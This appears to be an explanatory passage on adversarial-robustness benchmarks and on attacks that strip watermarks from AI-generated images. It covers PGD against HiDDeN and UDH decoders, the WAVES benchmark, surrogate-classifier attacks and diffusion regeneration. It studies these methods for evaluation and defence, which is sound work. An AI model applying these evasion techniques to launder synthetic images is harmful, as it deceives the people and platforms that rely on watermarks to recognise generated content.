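For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step, as in EOT. They left out FAB because its adversarial examples are so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw often makes the classifier correct again. Robust accuracy was below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. In one case it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

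### RobustBench's rules

A fixed set of attacks works only on some kinds of defence, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) restricts which models its leaderboard accepts. A model must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to the image, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that Athalye's team had broken with BPDA and EOT. Croce's team concedes that the rules could bias the leaderboard, since some excluded defences might be good, but it preferred reliable scores to a complete list.

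Entrants to RobustBench need a public paper and must share their trained weights with the team, though not necessarily with the public. The team then runs AutoAttack on the model. It may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy found by any attack.

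In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed 65.87% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. By April 2026, the top model on RobustBench had reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. This model is a very large network of the same general type as the MIT team's 2017 model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The MIT model ranked 79th. None of the ten best models was newer than 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that fewer researchers submit models.

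ImageNet is harder, even with half the ℓ∞ budget, and the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 59.6% in June 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 46.69% across the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard. Their accuracy on clean images was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or the closest standard design. A leaderboard that lists only the robust model's clean and robust accuracy doesn't show this difference.

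### Stopping when PGD goes in circles

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, and so does plain PGD with the commonly recommended 1,000 steps or more. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found a way to skip many of those PGD steps without changing the result.

PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum computes its next point from the current point alone. If it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves forever, so further steps won't change the label if the earlier ones haven't. In the two-pixel example, the fifth step returns to (0.60, 0.44), where the attack was after the third.

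Cycles are common because the highest loss often lies outside the budget. Gradient steps keep moving the image out of the budget, projection keeps bringing it back, and the attack ends up repeating a few points on the edge. Doldo's team stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of every perturbation and stops the attack when one recurs. They also stop the attack as soon as the label changes, a check that three popular attack libraries left out.

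They tested 12 models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was identical with and without the early stop for every model. On one ImageNet network, the early stop cut the total number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. It cut steps by as much as 96% on some CIFAR models. On two CIFAR-100 models, PGD rarely fell into cycles, so the early stop removed less than 2% of the steps, and checking for cycles took more time than it saved. When PGD could break an image, it usually did so within three steps.

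Stopping PGD early does not correct its mistakes. With a threshold of 0.598 in the two-pixel example, an early-stopping rule would correctly detect that PGD was stuck and report the image as robust, although Auto-PGD's shorter steps would find an adversarial example.

Doldo and colleagues argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image, accuracy was lower under PGD than under Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, by as much as 11 points. But some of their Auto-PGD results look wrong. On one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.35% accuracy after five Auto-PGD runs of 100 steps, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% after a single run on the same model and budget. More runs can't make an attack that much weaker, so the later test was probably faulty. Croce and Hein's figure is also slightly lower than the 62.02% accuracy under PGD.

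They also report that PGD came within one point of RobustBench's published scores on all but one of their ImageNet models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the attacks more directly by running both on the same 1,000 images. For 11 ImageNet models it lists, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. The choice of attack also changed the order of some models. One scored 48.4% under PGD and another 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the first fell to 42.4% and the second to 43.1%. Plain PGD takes little compute and is useful for clearing the easy images first, but it isn't precise enough to rank models a few points apart.

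### Where AutoAttack overstates robustness

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be very tight. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. For a provably robust CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. But these networks were built so that their behaviour within the perturbation budget is easy to analyse, which probably also makes them easier to attack well.

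The largest error on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, about 11 points, is for k-Winners-Take-All. The next three largest are for defences that add a component to an already robust network. MeanSparse, for example, replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself, which leaves regions where the gradient is zero. Another defence adds a neural ODE, a block based on differential equations. The table lists each modified network beside the one it was built on. The first two columns of scores are for AutoAttack, and the last is the lowest accuracy that RobustBench lists for the modified network under any attack.

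| Modification | Dataset | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every modification seemed to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but under the best attack, each modified network scored lower than the original. For MeanSparse, that attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA to replace the missing gradients. In July 2026, Bunzel still named the first MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10 because he ranked models by AutoAttack alone.

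RobustBench automatically warns of such cases by flagging a model if Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. An attack without gradients shouldn't find much that they missed. Croce and colleagues introduced the rule after testing k-Winners-Take-All, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. The leaderboard flags that model and the neural ODE, but not the MeanSparse models, so the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a model's reported robustness is accurate.

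Perturbations computed with Auto-PGD on the original network defeated the neural ODE defence when transferred to the modified network. An evaluator can run the same check on any defence that adds a component to an existing model, without knowing how the component works.

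## Attacking a watermark decoder directly: the Duke study of 2023

Neural watermark decoders had no test comparable to RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers. Until 2023, researchers mostly tested the decoders against ordinary image processing, such as JPEG compression and blur, and many performed well. In *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) of Duke University ran PGD against two of them. They wanted to know how small a change could make a detector treat a watermarked image as unmarked.

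### How the two watermarks learn to hide a message

The first target was HiDDeN, whose designers started from adversarial examples. If a change too faint to see can push a network towards a wrong label, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, reasoned, then a similar change should be able to carry a message that a network can read. Their training loop works as follows:

1. The encoder takes an image and a random string of bits, and produces a marked image.
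2. A noise layer distorts the marked image, for example by blurring or cropping it.
3. The decoder reads the distorted image and outputs a number for each bit.
4. A third network guesses whether an image carries a message.
5. A gradient step adjusts the encoder and decoder together.

The loss in the last step penalises wrongly decoded bits, changes to the image, and marks that the third network detects. Two constants weight the last two penalties relative to the first.

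JPEG compression includes a rounding step with no useful gradient, so Zhu's team trained with smooth approximations of JPEG that discard fine detail in much the same way. The resulting decoders also worked on images compressed with real JPEG. Another decoder recovered messages with high accuracy from crops that kept only 3.5% of the image.

The second target was *UDH* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). HiDDeN's encoder adapts the mark to each image, but UDH's encoder doesn't take the image as input. It turns the message into a faint pattern that can be added to any picture. The pattern is mostly fine, rapidly repeating detail, while photographs are mostly smoother areas, so the decoder can learn to separate the pattern from the picture. UDH was designed to hide whole images, so Jiang and colleagues converted each 256-bit message to a QR code first.

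Because UDH's decoder ignores smooth content, raising every pixel by 50 levels out of 255 had no measurable effect on the hidden image that Zhang's team recovered. A much smaller change can still destroy the message if an attacker chooses its direction. Both systems are trained to keep the average error low over the training images and distortions, while PGD searches for the worst change within a size limit.

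### Why the attacker needs only the decoder

A detector doesn't run the encoder, so an attacker who has a watermarked image only needs to know how the decoder's output changes when the image's pixels change.

Let F(I)ᵢ be the decoder's output for bit i of image I, before rounding. The decoder reads the bit as 1 if this number is above 0.5. For a marked image I and a target message t, the attacker can minimise

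the sum over all bits of (F(I + δ)ᵢ − tᵢ)²

The loss uses the outputs before rounding because the rounded bits have no useful gradient.

The same attack applies to systems that build the mark into the image generator, because they still need a decoder to read it. Stable Signature, for example, trains its encoder and decoder using HiDDeN's method, then fine-tunes the generator to embed the mark in place of the encoder.

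In the white-box part of the study, the attacker has the decoder's weights but not the encoder, the provider's message or the detection threshold. Such an attacker might download a published decoder, extract one from an app or get a leaked one. The decoder for Stable Diffusion's watermark was already public.

### How many matching bits count as a watermark

A decoder outputs a string of bits for any image, marked or not, so the provider has to decide how many matches are too many to be chance. Suppose the provider picks its n-bit message uniformly at random. Each bit that the decoder reads from an unmarked image then matches the provider's bit with probability one half. The number of matches, m, follows a binomial distribution:

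P(m = k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n bits match. If the detector flags an image when its bitwise accuracy exceeds a threshold τ, the false positive rate is the sum of these probabilities over every k greater than nτ.

If the message is 10 bits long, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings. One of them matches the provider's message in all ten places, 10 match in nine places and 45 match in eight. A detector that requires at least nine matches wrongly flags 11/1,024 of unmarked images, or 1.1%. If it requires only eight, the rate rises to 56/1,024, or 5.5%. A provider that tolerates a rate of 2% must therefore require nine matches, so it sets τ at 0.8.

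For 256 bits and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, Jiang and colleagues give a threshold of about 0.613, or 157 matching bits. The exact probability of more than 157 matches is 1.07 in 10,000, just over the target. The threshold is lower for longer messages because the fraction of bits that match by chance tends to be closer to one half. The standard deviation of that fraction is 0.5/√n for n bits, which is 0.16 for 10 bits and 0.03 for 256.

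This calculation averages over all the messages the provider might have picked, but a real provider picks one message and keeps it. If a decoder output the same string for every unmarked image, most messages would give no false positives, but about 1 in 10,000 would cause the detector to flag every unmarked image. Real decoders are much less extreme, and the false positive rates Jiang's team measured followed the formula closely. But they used only 100 unmarked images from each dataset, too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000.

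In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note that individual bits usually do not behave like fair coin flips, and they set the threshold from measured scores instead of assuming that they do. For a new image, they count how many of N reserved unmarked images score at least as high, add 1 and divide by N + 1. If none of 9,999 unmarked images does, the result is 1 in 10,000.

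### Why flipping every bit fails

The most obvious attack treats each bit as a two-class label and tries to make the decoder misclassify every one. Its target message t is the decoder's original reading of the marked image with every bit flipped. If the decoder originally read 29 of 30 bits correctly, it reads only 1 correctly after a successful attack, and a detector that flags only high accuracy misses the image.

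However, an unmarked image would almost never score 1 out of 30. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed a double-tail detector, which flags an image if its bitwise accuracy is above τ or below 1 − τ. It catches every image this attack produces, because flipping the bits changes an original accuracy a above τ to 1 − a, which is below 1 − τ. In the experiments, the attack's success rate was 100% against the ordinary detector and 0% against the double-tail one. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* had caught PGD's adversarial examples for a similar reason.

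The second tail doubles the false positive rate at a given threshold, so the provider has to raise the threshold a little. In the 10-bit example, flagging images with nine or more matches or with one or fewer gives a false positive rate of 22/1,024, or 2.1%. This exceeds the 2% limit, so the provider can flag only images with ten matches or none. The table shows how many matches each detector requires.

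| Message length | Target false positive rate | Ordinary detector flags | Double-tail detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2% | 9 or more | 10, or 0 |
| 30 bits (HiDDeN) | 1 in 10,000 | 26 or more | 26 or more, or 4 or fewer |
| 256 bits (UDH) | 1 in 10,000 | 158 or more | 160 or more, or 96 or fewer |

For 256 bits, the double-tail threshold is about 0.621. For 30 bits, both detectors can use a threshold of 0.83, because requiring 26 matches already keeps the ordinary detector's false positive rate below half the target.

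### Aiming for a random message

To evade a two-tailed detector, the attacker needs an accuracy near one half, but can't measure the accuracy without the provider's message, which the attacker doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues solved this by picking the target t at random, because a random string matches about half the bits of any message. If PGD can make the decoder output t, the attacked image therefore has about the same accuracy as an unwatermarked one.

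An attacker could also read the message from the marked image and try to flip half of its bits, but that is guaranteed to work only if the decoder reads the message correctly. A random target works for every possible message, regardless of the decoder's accuracy.

The attack allows a small share of the target bits, e, to come out wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that its success rate against the double-tail detector is at least

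2 · P(m ≤ (τ − e)n) − 1

where m again follows the binomial distribution. With e = 0.01, the formula gives 99.97% for a 30-bit message with a threshold of 0.83, and also for a 256-bit message with a threshold of 0.621.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help the provider much. With 30 bits and e = 0.01, every bit has to match the target, since a single wrong bit is already an error of 3.3%. The decoded message is then a uniformly random string, so its number of matches has the same distribution as an unmarked image's, and no rule based only on that number can tell the two groups apart. For example, a double-tail detector with τ = 0.6 would flag 20% of the attacked images and 20% of the unmarked ones.

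A provider might check something else, such as how close the decoder's outputs are to 0 or 1 before rounding. An attacker who has the decoder could presumably add that quantity to the loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they matched the logits of ordinary images.

### PGD inside a search for the smallest budget

PGD needs a perturbation budget, and the attacker wants the smallest one that works. Jiang and colleagues look for it by binary search, running PGD at each candidate budget, much as Carlini and Wagner searched for the best constant in their attack. Each run starts from the watermarked image and takes up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if the decoder's output matches the target message to within the permitted share of wrong bits.

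The team stepped along the raw gradient instead of its sign. When the largest change to any pixel value exceeded the budget r, they scaled all the changes down by the same factor so that the largest equalled r, instead of clipping each value separately. With a budget of 0.10, scaling turns the change (0.12, 0.09) into (0.10, 0.075), whereas clipping would give (0.10, 0.09). Scaling keeps the direction of the change but leaves part of the budget unused.

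The outer search begins with a range of 0 to 2 for r and tries the midpoint. If PGD succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the lower end. Suppose PGD succeeds on an image whenever r is at least 0.03. The search tries 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, and PGD succeeds each time. It fails at the next value, 0.0156, and the search then narrows the range around 0.03. The search stops after 11 runs, when the range is narrower than 0.001. This takes at most 55,000 gradient steps per image, and usually far fewer because successful runs end early.

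Squared error, absolute error, cosine similarity and cross-entropy losses all led to similar success rates and perturbations. The loss only guided the search, because every run had to satisfy the same condition on the decoded bits before it could stop.

PGD can fail at a perturbation budget where a better attack would succeed, so the perturbation sizes in the study are upper bounds on the size an attacker needs.

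### What the attack cost in image quality

The team trained HiDDeN with 30-bit messages and UDH with 256-bit messages on 10,000 images from each of three photograph collections. They then tested 100 watermarked images from each collection, all scaled to 128 by 128 pixels. Without an attack, the detectors made almost no errors at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.95 for HiDDeN and from 0.6 to 0.99 for UDH.

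Jiang and colleagues compared PGD with JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and changes to brightness and contrast. They tuned each of these four methods to the detector's threshold, an advantage they did not give PGD. All four still had to change the images much more to match PGD's success rate. When the team limited them to changes no larger than PGD's, none of them evaded detection on any image.

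PGD's measured success rates stayed close to the theoretical bound. Targeting a random message also required smaller changes to the image than flipping every bit of the watermark, presumably because a random message already matches about half of those bits.

The team also tested attackers who had no access to the decoder. Perturbations computed on a surrogate decoder often failed to transfer, and their success rate dropped to zero as the detector's threshold fell. An attack that used only the detector's yes-or-no answers always succeeded. The table gives the largest change each method made to any pixel value, averaged over images from one collection, when it evaded the HiDDeN detector on all or nearly all of them.

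| Method | Share of the pixel range | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Query attack, 30 queries per image | 0.032 | 8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.109 | 28 |
| JPEG compression | 0.211 | 54 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.395 | 101 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.439 | 112 |

The ℓ∞ norm can exaggerate how much the ordinary methods change an image, because it measures only the largest change to any pixel, and blur changes a few pixels along sharp edges by a large amount. For the white-box comparison, the team also measured the ℓ2 norm and structural similarity, a score meant to follow human judgements of image quality. PGD still changed the images much less than the other methods by these measures.

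Stable Diffusion's own watermark used a 136-bit message and a hand-designed encoder and decoder instead of neural networks. Moderate JPEG compression, at a quality setting of about 80, was enough to reduce its bitwise accuracy to around one half without noticeably harming the image.

### Training the watermark against the attack

Training with a noise layer resembles adversarial training, and Jiang and colleagues call it that. To harden HiDDeN and UDH, they drew the distortion at random from six options: no change, the four ordinary methods and the PGD attack.

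PGD had to make larger changes to fool the hardened decoders, but these preserved the image's appearance and were still much smaller than the changes ordinary methods needed. The success rate stayed the same because the search keeps raising the budget until PGD reaches its target, so the size of the change is the only measure of robustness to this attack.

Hardening also made the mark harder to read. Even without an attack, HiDDeN's average bitwise accuracy fell to about 0.87, or 26 of 30 bits. A detector needs 26 matching bits for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, so it would probably miss many unaltered marked images.

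These results don't show how robust a watermark could become. If the six options were equally likely, only about one in six of the decoder's training images was attacked with PGD, whereas the MIT team attacked every training image. The MIT team also found that small networks gain little from PGD training. A larger decoder trained only on attacked images might do better, but it might also need a more visible mark.

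*Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) still uses the Duke attack as its example of a white-box threat. Its defence trains in stages, and the first stage counters adversarial attacks mainly by retraining the encoder, changing the decoder only slightly. Since the attacker doesn't need the encoder, the retraining is meant to produce marked images that are harder to attack even when the attacker knows the decoder.

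Jiang and colleagues recommended watermarks with a proof of robustness instead. If the proof guarantees a bitwise accuracy of at least 0.85 for every change of up to 0.03, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 will flag every marked image changed within that limit. Later designs provide such proofs or depend on a secret key.

### Whether to publish the detector

A watermark is more useful if more people can check it. Jiang and colleagues describe four ways to deploy a detector, which differ in what an attacker can obtain.

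| Arrangement | What an attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| The provider checks images that users upload | Yes-or-no answers, or the decoder through a leak or break-in |
| Selected partners, such as social networks, run the detector | Answers, by seeing which uploads a partner blocks, or the decoder if a partner leaks it |
| Users run the detector in an app or browser plug-in | Answers, or the decoder by reverse engineering |
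| The provider publishes the decoder and its message | The decoder and the message |

The first arrangement protects the decoder best, but every check then has to go through the provider, whose servers can become a bottleneck. Gowal and colleagues expect social networks, search engines and companies collecting training data to check most images shared online. They therefore expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, which adds to the pressure to share the decoders.

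Once a decoder is public, anyone with a marked image can run the Duke attack on their own computer, without sending queries that the provider might notice. Keeping the threshold secret does not prevent this, nor does keeping the message secret, because the attack works for any message. Cao and colleagues apply the cryptographic principle of a public algorithm and a secret key to image watermarks, but HiDDeN and UDH have no such key, so the only secret that protects them from the attack is the decoder's weights.

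In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), a study of text watermarks, attackers who knew everything about the detector removed the mark almost every time by rephrasing. They also forged marks in up to 79% of attempts on one scheme. Attackers who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at forgery, but the answers helped them remove marks, because they could try increasingly strong edits and stop at the first that worked. The paper concludes that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector, but says a public yes-or-no service is less dangerous because query limits can slow an attacker down. The percentages don't carry over to images, because attacks on text change words instead of pixel values. In the Duke study, a few dozen queries per image were enough, so query limits protect better against someone laundering thousands of images than against someone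 with one important fake.

A watermark is still somewhat useful after its provider publishes the decoder, because most people have no reason to remove the mark and a public detector can identify their images quickly and easily. But a missing mark is then very weak evidence that an image is genuine, since anyone who wanted to remove it could have.

### SynthID-Image and other recent detectors

By October 2025, Google had used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames, and had opened the verification service only to trusted testers. Like HiDDeN, SynthID-Image adds the mark to a finished image with a neural encoder and reads it with a neural decoder.

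Its threat model covers attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, copy the models or extract secret keys. It distinguishes them by what they can see, from a service's answers to the full weights, and by whether they have both the marked and unmarked versions of an image. Gowal and colleagues say they tested against stronger attacks than they expect in practice. Their main goal is to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, which they call more achievable than defending against "a determined white-box adversary". They do not claim to stop an attacker who has the decoder.

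This goal depends on how Google deploys the system. When a company releases an open watermark model, Gowal and colleagues consider removal a less relevant threat because adversarial examples make it so easy. Forgery then matters more. They also warn that an attacker could use an open model as a surrogate to attack private models from the same family. A provider that wants to publish one detector and keep another secret should therefore avoid building both from closely related models.

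If a decoder leaks, the provider may be able to limit the damage by updating it. The encoder is hard to change because marked images stay in circulation, but Gowal and colleagues report that they can update the decoder continuously while it still reads old marks. An update could block perturbations made for the leaked version, but it might not block all of them, since perturbations often transfer between similar networks.

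The published scores for SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, measure robustness to ordinary transformations, not to attacks that follow a decoder's gradients. Gowal's team applied 30 transformations, including rotations, filters, noise and compression, to 10,000 photographs. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images, and the best of the seven rival models detected 90.62%. At the strongest settings, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. Google ran these tests on its own system. HiDDeN's designers had also reported robustness to blurring, cropping and compression, but PGD still removed its mark with small changes.

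White-box tests of other recent watermarks suggest that the weakness remains. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) compares two neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, with an older design called Broken Arrows. An attacker with full access could erase one of the neural marks with a change of about 60 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure on which higher values mean smaller changes. This is about the same as changing one pixel value in fifteen by a single level. Erasing the Broken Arrows mark every time took a change of about 40 decibels, which is roughly ten times as large on average. Gowal and colleagues list white-box security for open watermark models as future work.

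## Attacking watermarks without the detector: the WAVES benchmark

The Duke attack needs the watermark decoder, which providers such as Google keep private. An attacker who can't get the decoder can compute a perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on three watermarks as part of a benchmark of 26 attacks. Eight of the attacks use PGD, twelve are ordinary distortions such as cropping, blur and compression, and six rebuild the image with a generative model.

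The same attacks had very different effects on the three watermarks, mainly because each detector reads its mark in a different way.

### How the three watermarks work

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work mostly on a compressed version of the picture, called its latent representation. An image encoder turns the pixels into this shorter list of numbers, and an image decoder turns the numbers back into pixels. To make a new picture, the generator starts with a latent representation made of random noise, removes the noise in many small steps and decodes the result. The image encoder and decoder are separate from any watermark encoder and decoder, and some companies use publicly available image encoders and decoders.

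Tree-Ring writes a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise, and the generator then turns this noise into a picture as usual. To read the watermark, the detector passes the picture through the image encoder, runs the generator's steps backwards to estimate the starting noise, and checks its frequencies for the rings. Tree-Ring doesn't require any training.

Stable Signature fine-tunes the image decoder so that every picture it produces carries the message. A watermark decoder like HiDDeN's then reads the bits directly from the pixels.

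StegaStamp marks a finished picture, as HiDDeN does. Its designers wanted to hide web links in photographs that people would print and photograph again, so they trained the encoder and decoder with strong distortions applied to the marked image between them. The resulting mark is hard to destroy by accident but can leave visible artifacts.

### Measuring detection at a fixed false positive rate

An and colleagues report the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. The evaluator sets the detection threshold so that only one in a thousand unmarked images exceeds it, then measures the share of marked images that still exceed it after the attack. A rate of 1.000 means the detector catches every marked image despite the attack, and 0.001 means it flags marked images no more often than unmarked ones.

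Other studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. If 1% of unmarked images score above every marked image and the other 99% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.99. But if the threshold is set so that only 0.1% of unmarked images exceed it, every marked image scores below it and the detector finds none of them.

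An's team ran each attack at several strengths on images from three collections, and the rates below are averages over all strengths and collections. The PGD attacks used ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, so an average near one half can mean that detection was good at the smallest budget and almost absent at the largest.

WAVES also combines eight measures of image quality into a single damage score. The least damaged tenth of all attacked images in the benchmark score below 0.1, and the most damaged tenth score above 0.9.

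### Pushing an image's embedding away from the original

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder computes for an image. The latent representation is one example, and image classifiers compute others in their inner layers. Given a public encoder f and a marked image x, the attacker uses PGD to

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack uses no label, message or key. The distance has its minimum of zero at the original image, so PGD has to start from another point within the budget.

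The table gives the average detection rates after attacks on five public encoders. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions.

| Encoder attacked | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's own image encoder | 0.448 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| An encoder of a different design, trained on the same images | 0.888 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CLIP | 0.932 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
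| The image encoder of SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model | 0.934 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.953 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Tree-Ring's detector starts by running the generator's image encoder. An attacker can therefore disrupt detection without knowing where the rings are, by perturbing the image so that the encoder's output moves far from its original value. Every later step then uses the wrong input, and the detector recovers the wrong starting noise. At the larger perturbation budgets, detection fell almost to zero.

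The detectors for Stable Signature and StegaStamp don't use the generator's image encoder. Their designers trained the watermark decoders separately, and An and colleagues think these decoders respond to different features than the public encoders do. If so, a perturbation that greatly changes an embedding may hardly affect the decoded bits.

The attack's success against Tree-Ring depends on whether the attacker has the right encoder. An and colleagues note that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used a public encoder, and advise companies that watermark images not to do so. A private encoder would make the attack much weaker, although attacks using the other encoders in the table still removed some marks.

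### Crossing the boundary of a surrogate detector

An attacker who has collected enough marked images can train a classifier to recognise them. The attacker then runs targeted PGD on this surrogate detector until the image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. The attack succeeds if the real detector also no longer detects the mark.

An's team used a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and trained it on three different tasks:

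| What the surrogate learned to tell apart | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked images from the same generator | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Marked images and real photographs | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Marked images from two users with different messages | 0.492 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The surrogate trained on marked and unmarked images from one generator removed many Tree-Ring marks, but it hadn't learned to find the rings. When An and colleagues used it to add a mark to clean images, the real detector didn't recognise the mark. They found that the perturbations disturbed the whole latent representation, which is enough to destroy the pattern but not to write a new one. An outsider would struggle to collect this training set from a company that marks all its output, because the company never releases unmarked images from the same generator.

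Real photographs are easy to collect, but the attack using a surrogate trained on them had no effect on Tree-Ring. Generated pictures differ from photographs in many ways, and the surrogate probably learned some of those differences instead of the watermark. PGD then changed features that the real detector does not use.

Comparing two users' images solves this problem. Both sets come from the same generator, and the team used the same prompts, so the main consistent difference is the message. An attacker would only need marked images from two accounts. The perturbations were meant to make one user's pictures look like the other's, but the detector often attributed the altered pictures to a third user. These perturbations also lowered the detection rate as much as those made with the surrogate trained on marked and unmarked images.

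These attacks did little visible damage. Their average damage scores on Tree-Ring images were about 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the attack on the generator's image encoder and 0.65 for rotating the picture.

Perturbations didn't transfer to Stable Signature or StegaStamp, even when the surrogate classified images accurately. High accuracy shows only that the surrogate learned some feature that separates the two sets of images, and the real decoder may use a different one.

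### Why a diffusion model removes Stable Signature

Stable Signature resisted all eight PGD attacks but failed against an attack that uses no adversarial gradients. The attacker adds noise to the watermarked image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which produces a new image with nearly the same content. Unlike PGD, this attack doesn't increase a loss or project the image back into a perturbation budget. An's team used an older diffusion model than the one that had generated the images.

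| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regeneration | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.943 |
| Two in a row | 0.510 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Four in a row | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.909 |

An and colleagues attribute the result to Stable Signature's use of a fine-tuned image decoder to write the message. The regenerated picture comes from a different decoder that was not trained to write it. Passing pictures through a public image encoder and decoder lowered Stable Signature's detection rate to 0.217, even without added noise.

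That can't be the whole explanation, because StegaStamp's mark usually survives even though the new image decoder doesn't help it either. A stronger mark is also more likely to survive the added noise.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, made this argument precise. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average ℓ2 change that would turn one collection into the other. Let d be that distance divided by the standard deviation of the added noise, after allowing for the scaling that diffusion models apply to the image. For any detector,

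share of marked images missed + share of unmarked images flagged ≥ 1 − erf(d / 2√2)

where erf is the error function from statistics. If d is 1, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.62, and a detector that guesses at random has a total of 1. If d is 4, the guaranteed total is only 0.05. The bound holds for any denoising method, because a denoiser sees only the noisy picture and can't restore information that the noise has destroyed.

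The team's measurements mostly followed the same pattern. The average ℓ2 distance between a marked image and its unmarked counterpart was between 4 and 7 for four faint watermarks, 17 for StegaStamp, and 118 for Tree-Ring, which changes the content of the picture. After one moderate regeneration, the AUROC was 0.54 for one of the faint watermarks, 0.97 for StegaStamp and 0.98 for Tree-Ring.

Tree-Ring looks much more robust in those results than in WAVES, where one regeneration reduced its detection rate to 0.612. The studies used different diffusion models and noise levels, but their different measures may also explain part of the gap. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still miss many watermarks at a strict threshold.

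StegaStamp had weaknesses in WAVES too, but they came from ordinary distortions. Rotation lowered its average detection rate to 0.357 and blur to 0.414. The benchmark counts rotation as heavy damage, partly because some of its quality measures compare images pixel by pixel, but someone spreading a fake picture might not mind a slight tilt.

### A simple classifier as the surrogate

Saberi and colleagues attacked Tree-Ring and StegaStamp through a surrogate classifier before WAVES appeared. For each watermark, they trained a ResNet-18 on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images, and it reached more than 99.8% accuracy on new images. They then ran PGD against the classifier and tested the resulting images on the real detector.

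With a budget of 2/255, Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.14. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks unmarked images above marked ones. This was possible because the team also perturbed unmarked images to make them look marked, so the figure doesn't measure removal alone. StegaStamp's AUROC was still 1.000 at 4/255, but fell to 0.923 at 8/255 and 0.492 at 12/255, which is no better than guessing. The team warned that changes of 12/255 may be visible.

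These results partly conflict with WAVES. Saberi and colleagues report that for Tree-Ring, real photographs worked as well as unmarked generated images for training the surrogate. In WAVES, a surrogate trained with photographs had no effect. Both teams used a ResNet-18 and took their photographs from ImageNet, so some other detail of the training probably explains the different results. One failed surrogate attack is therefore weak evidence that a watermark is safe from such attacks.

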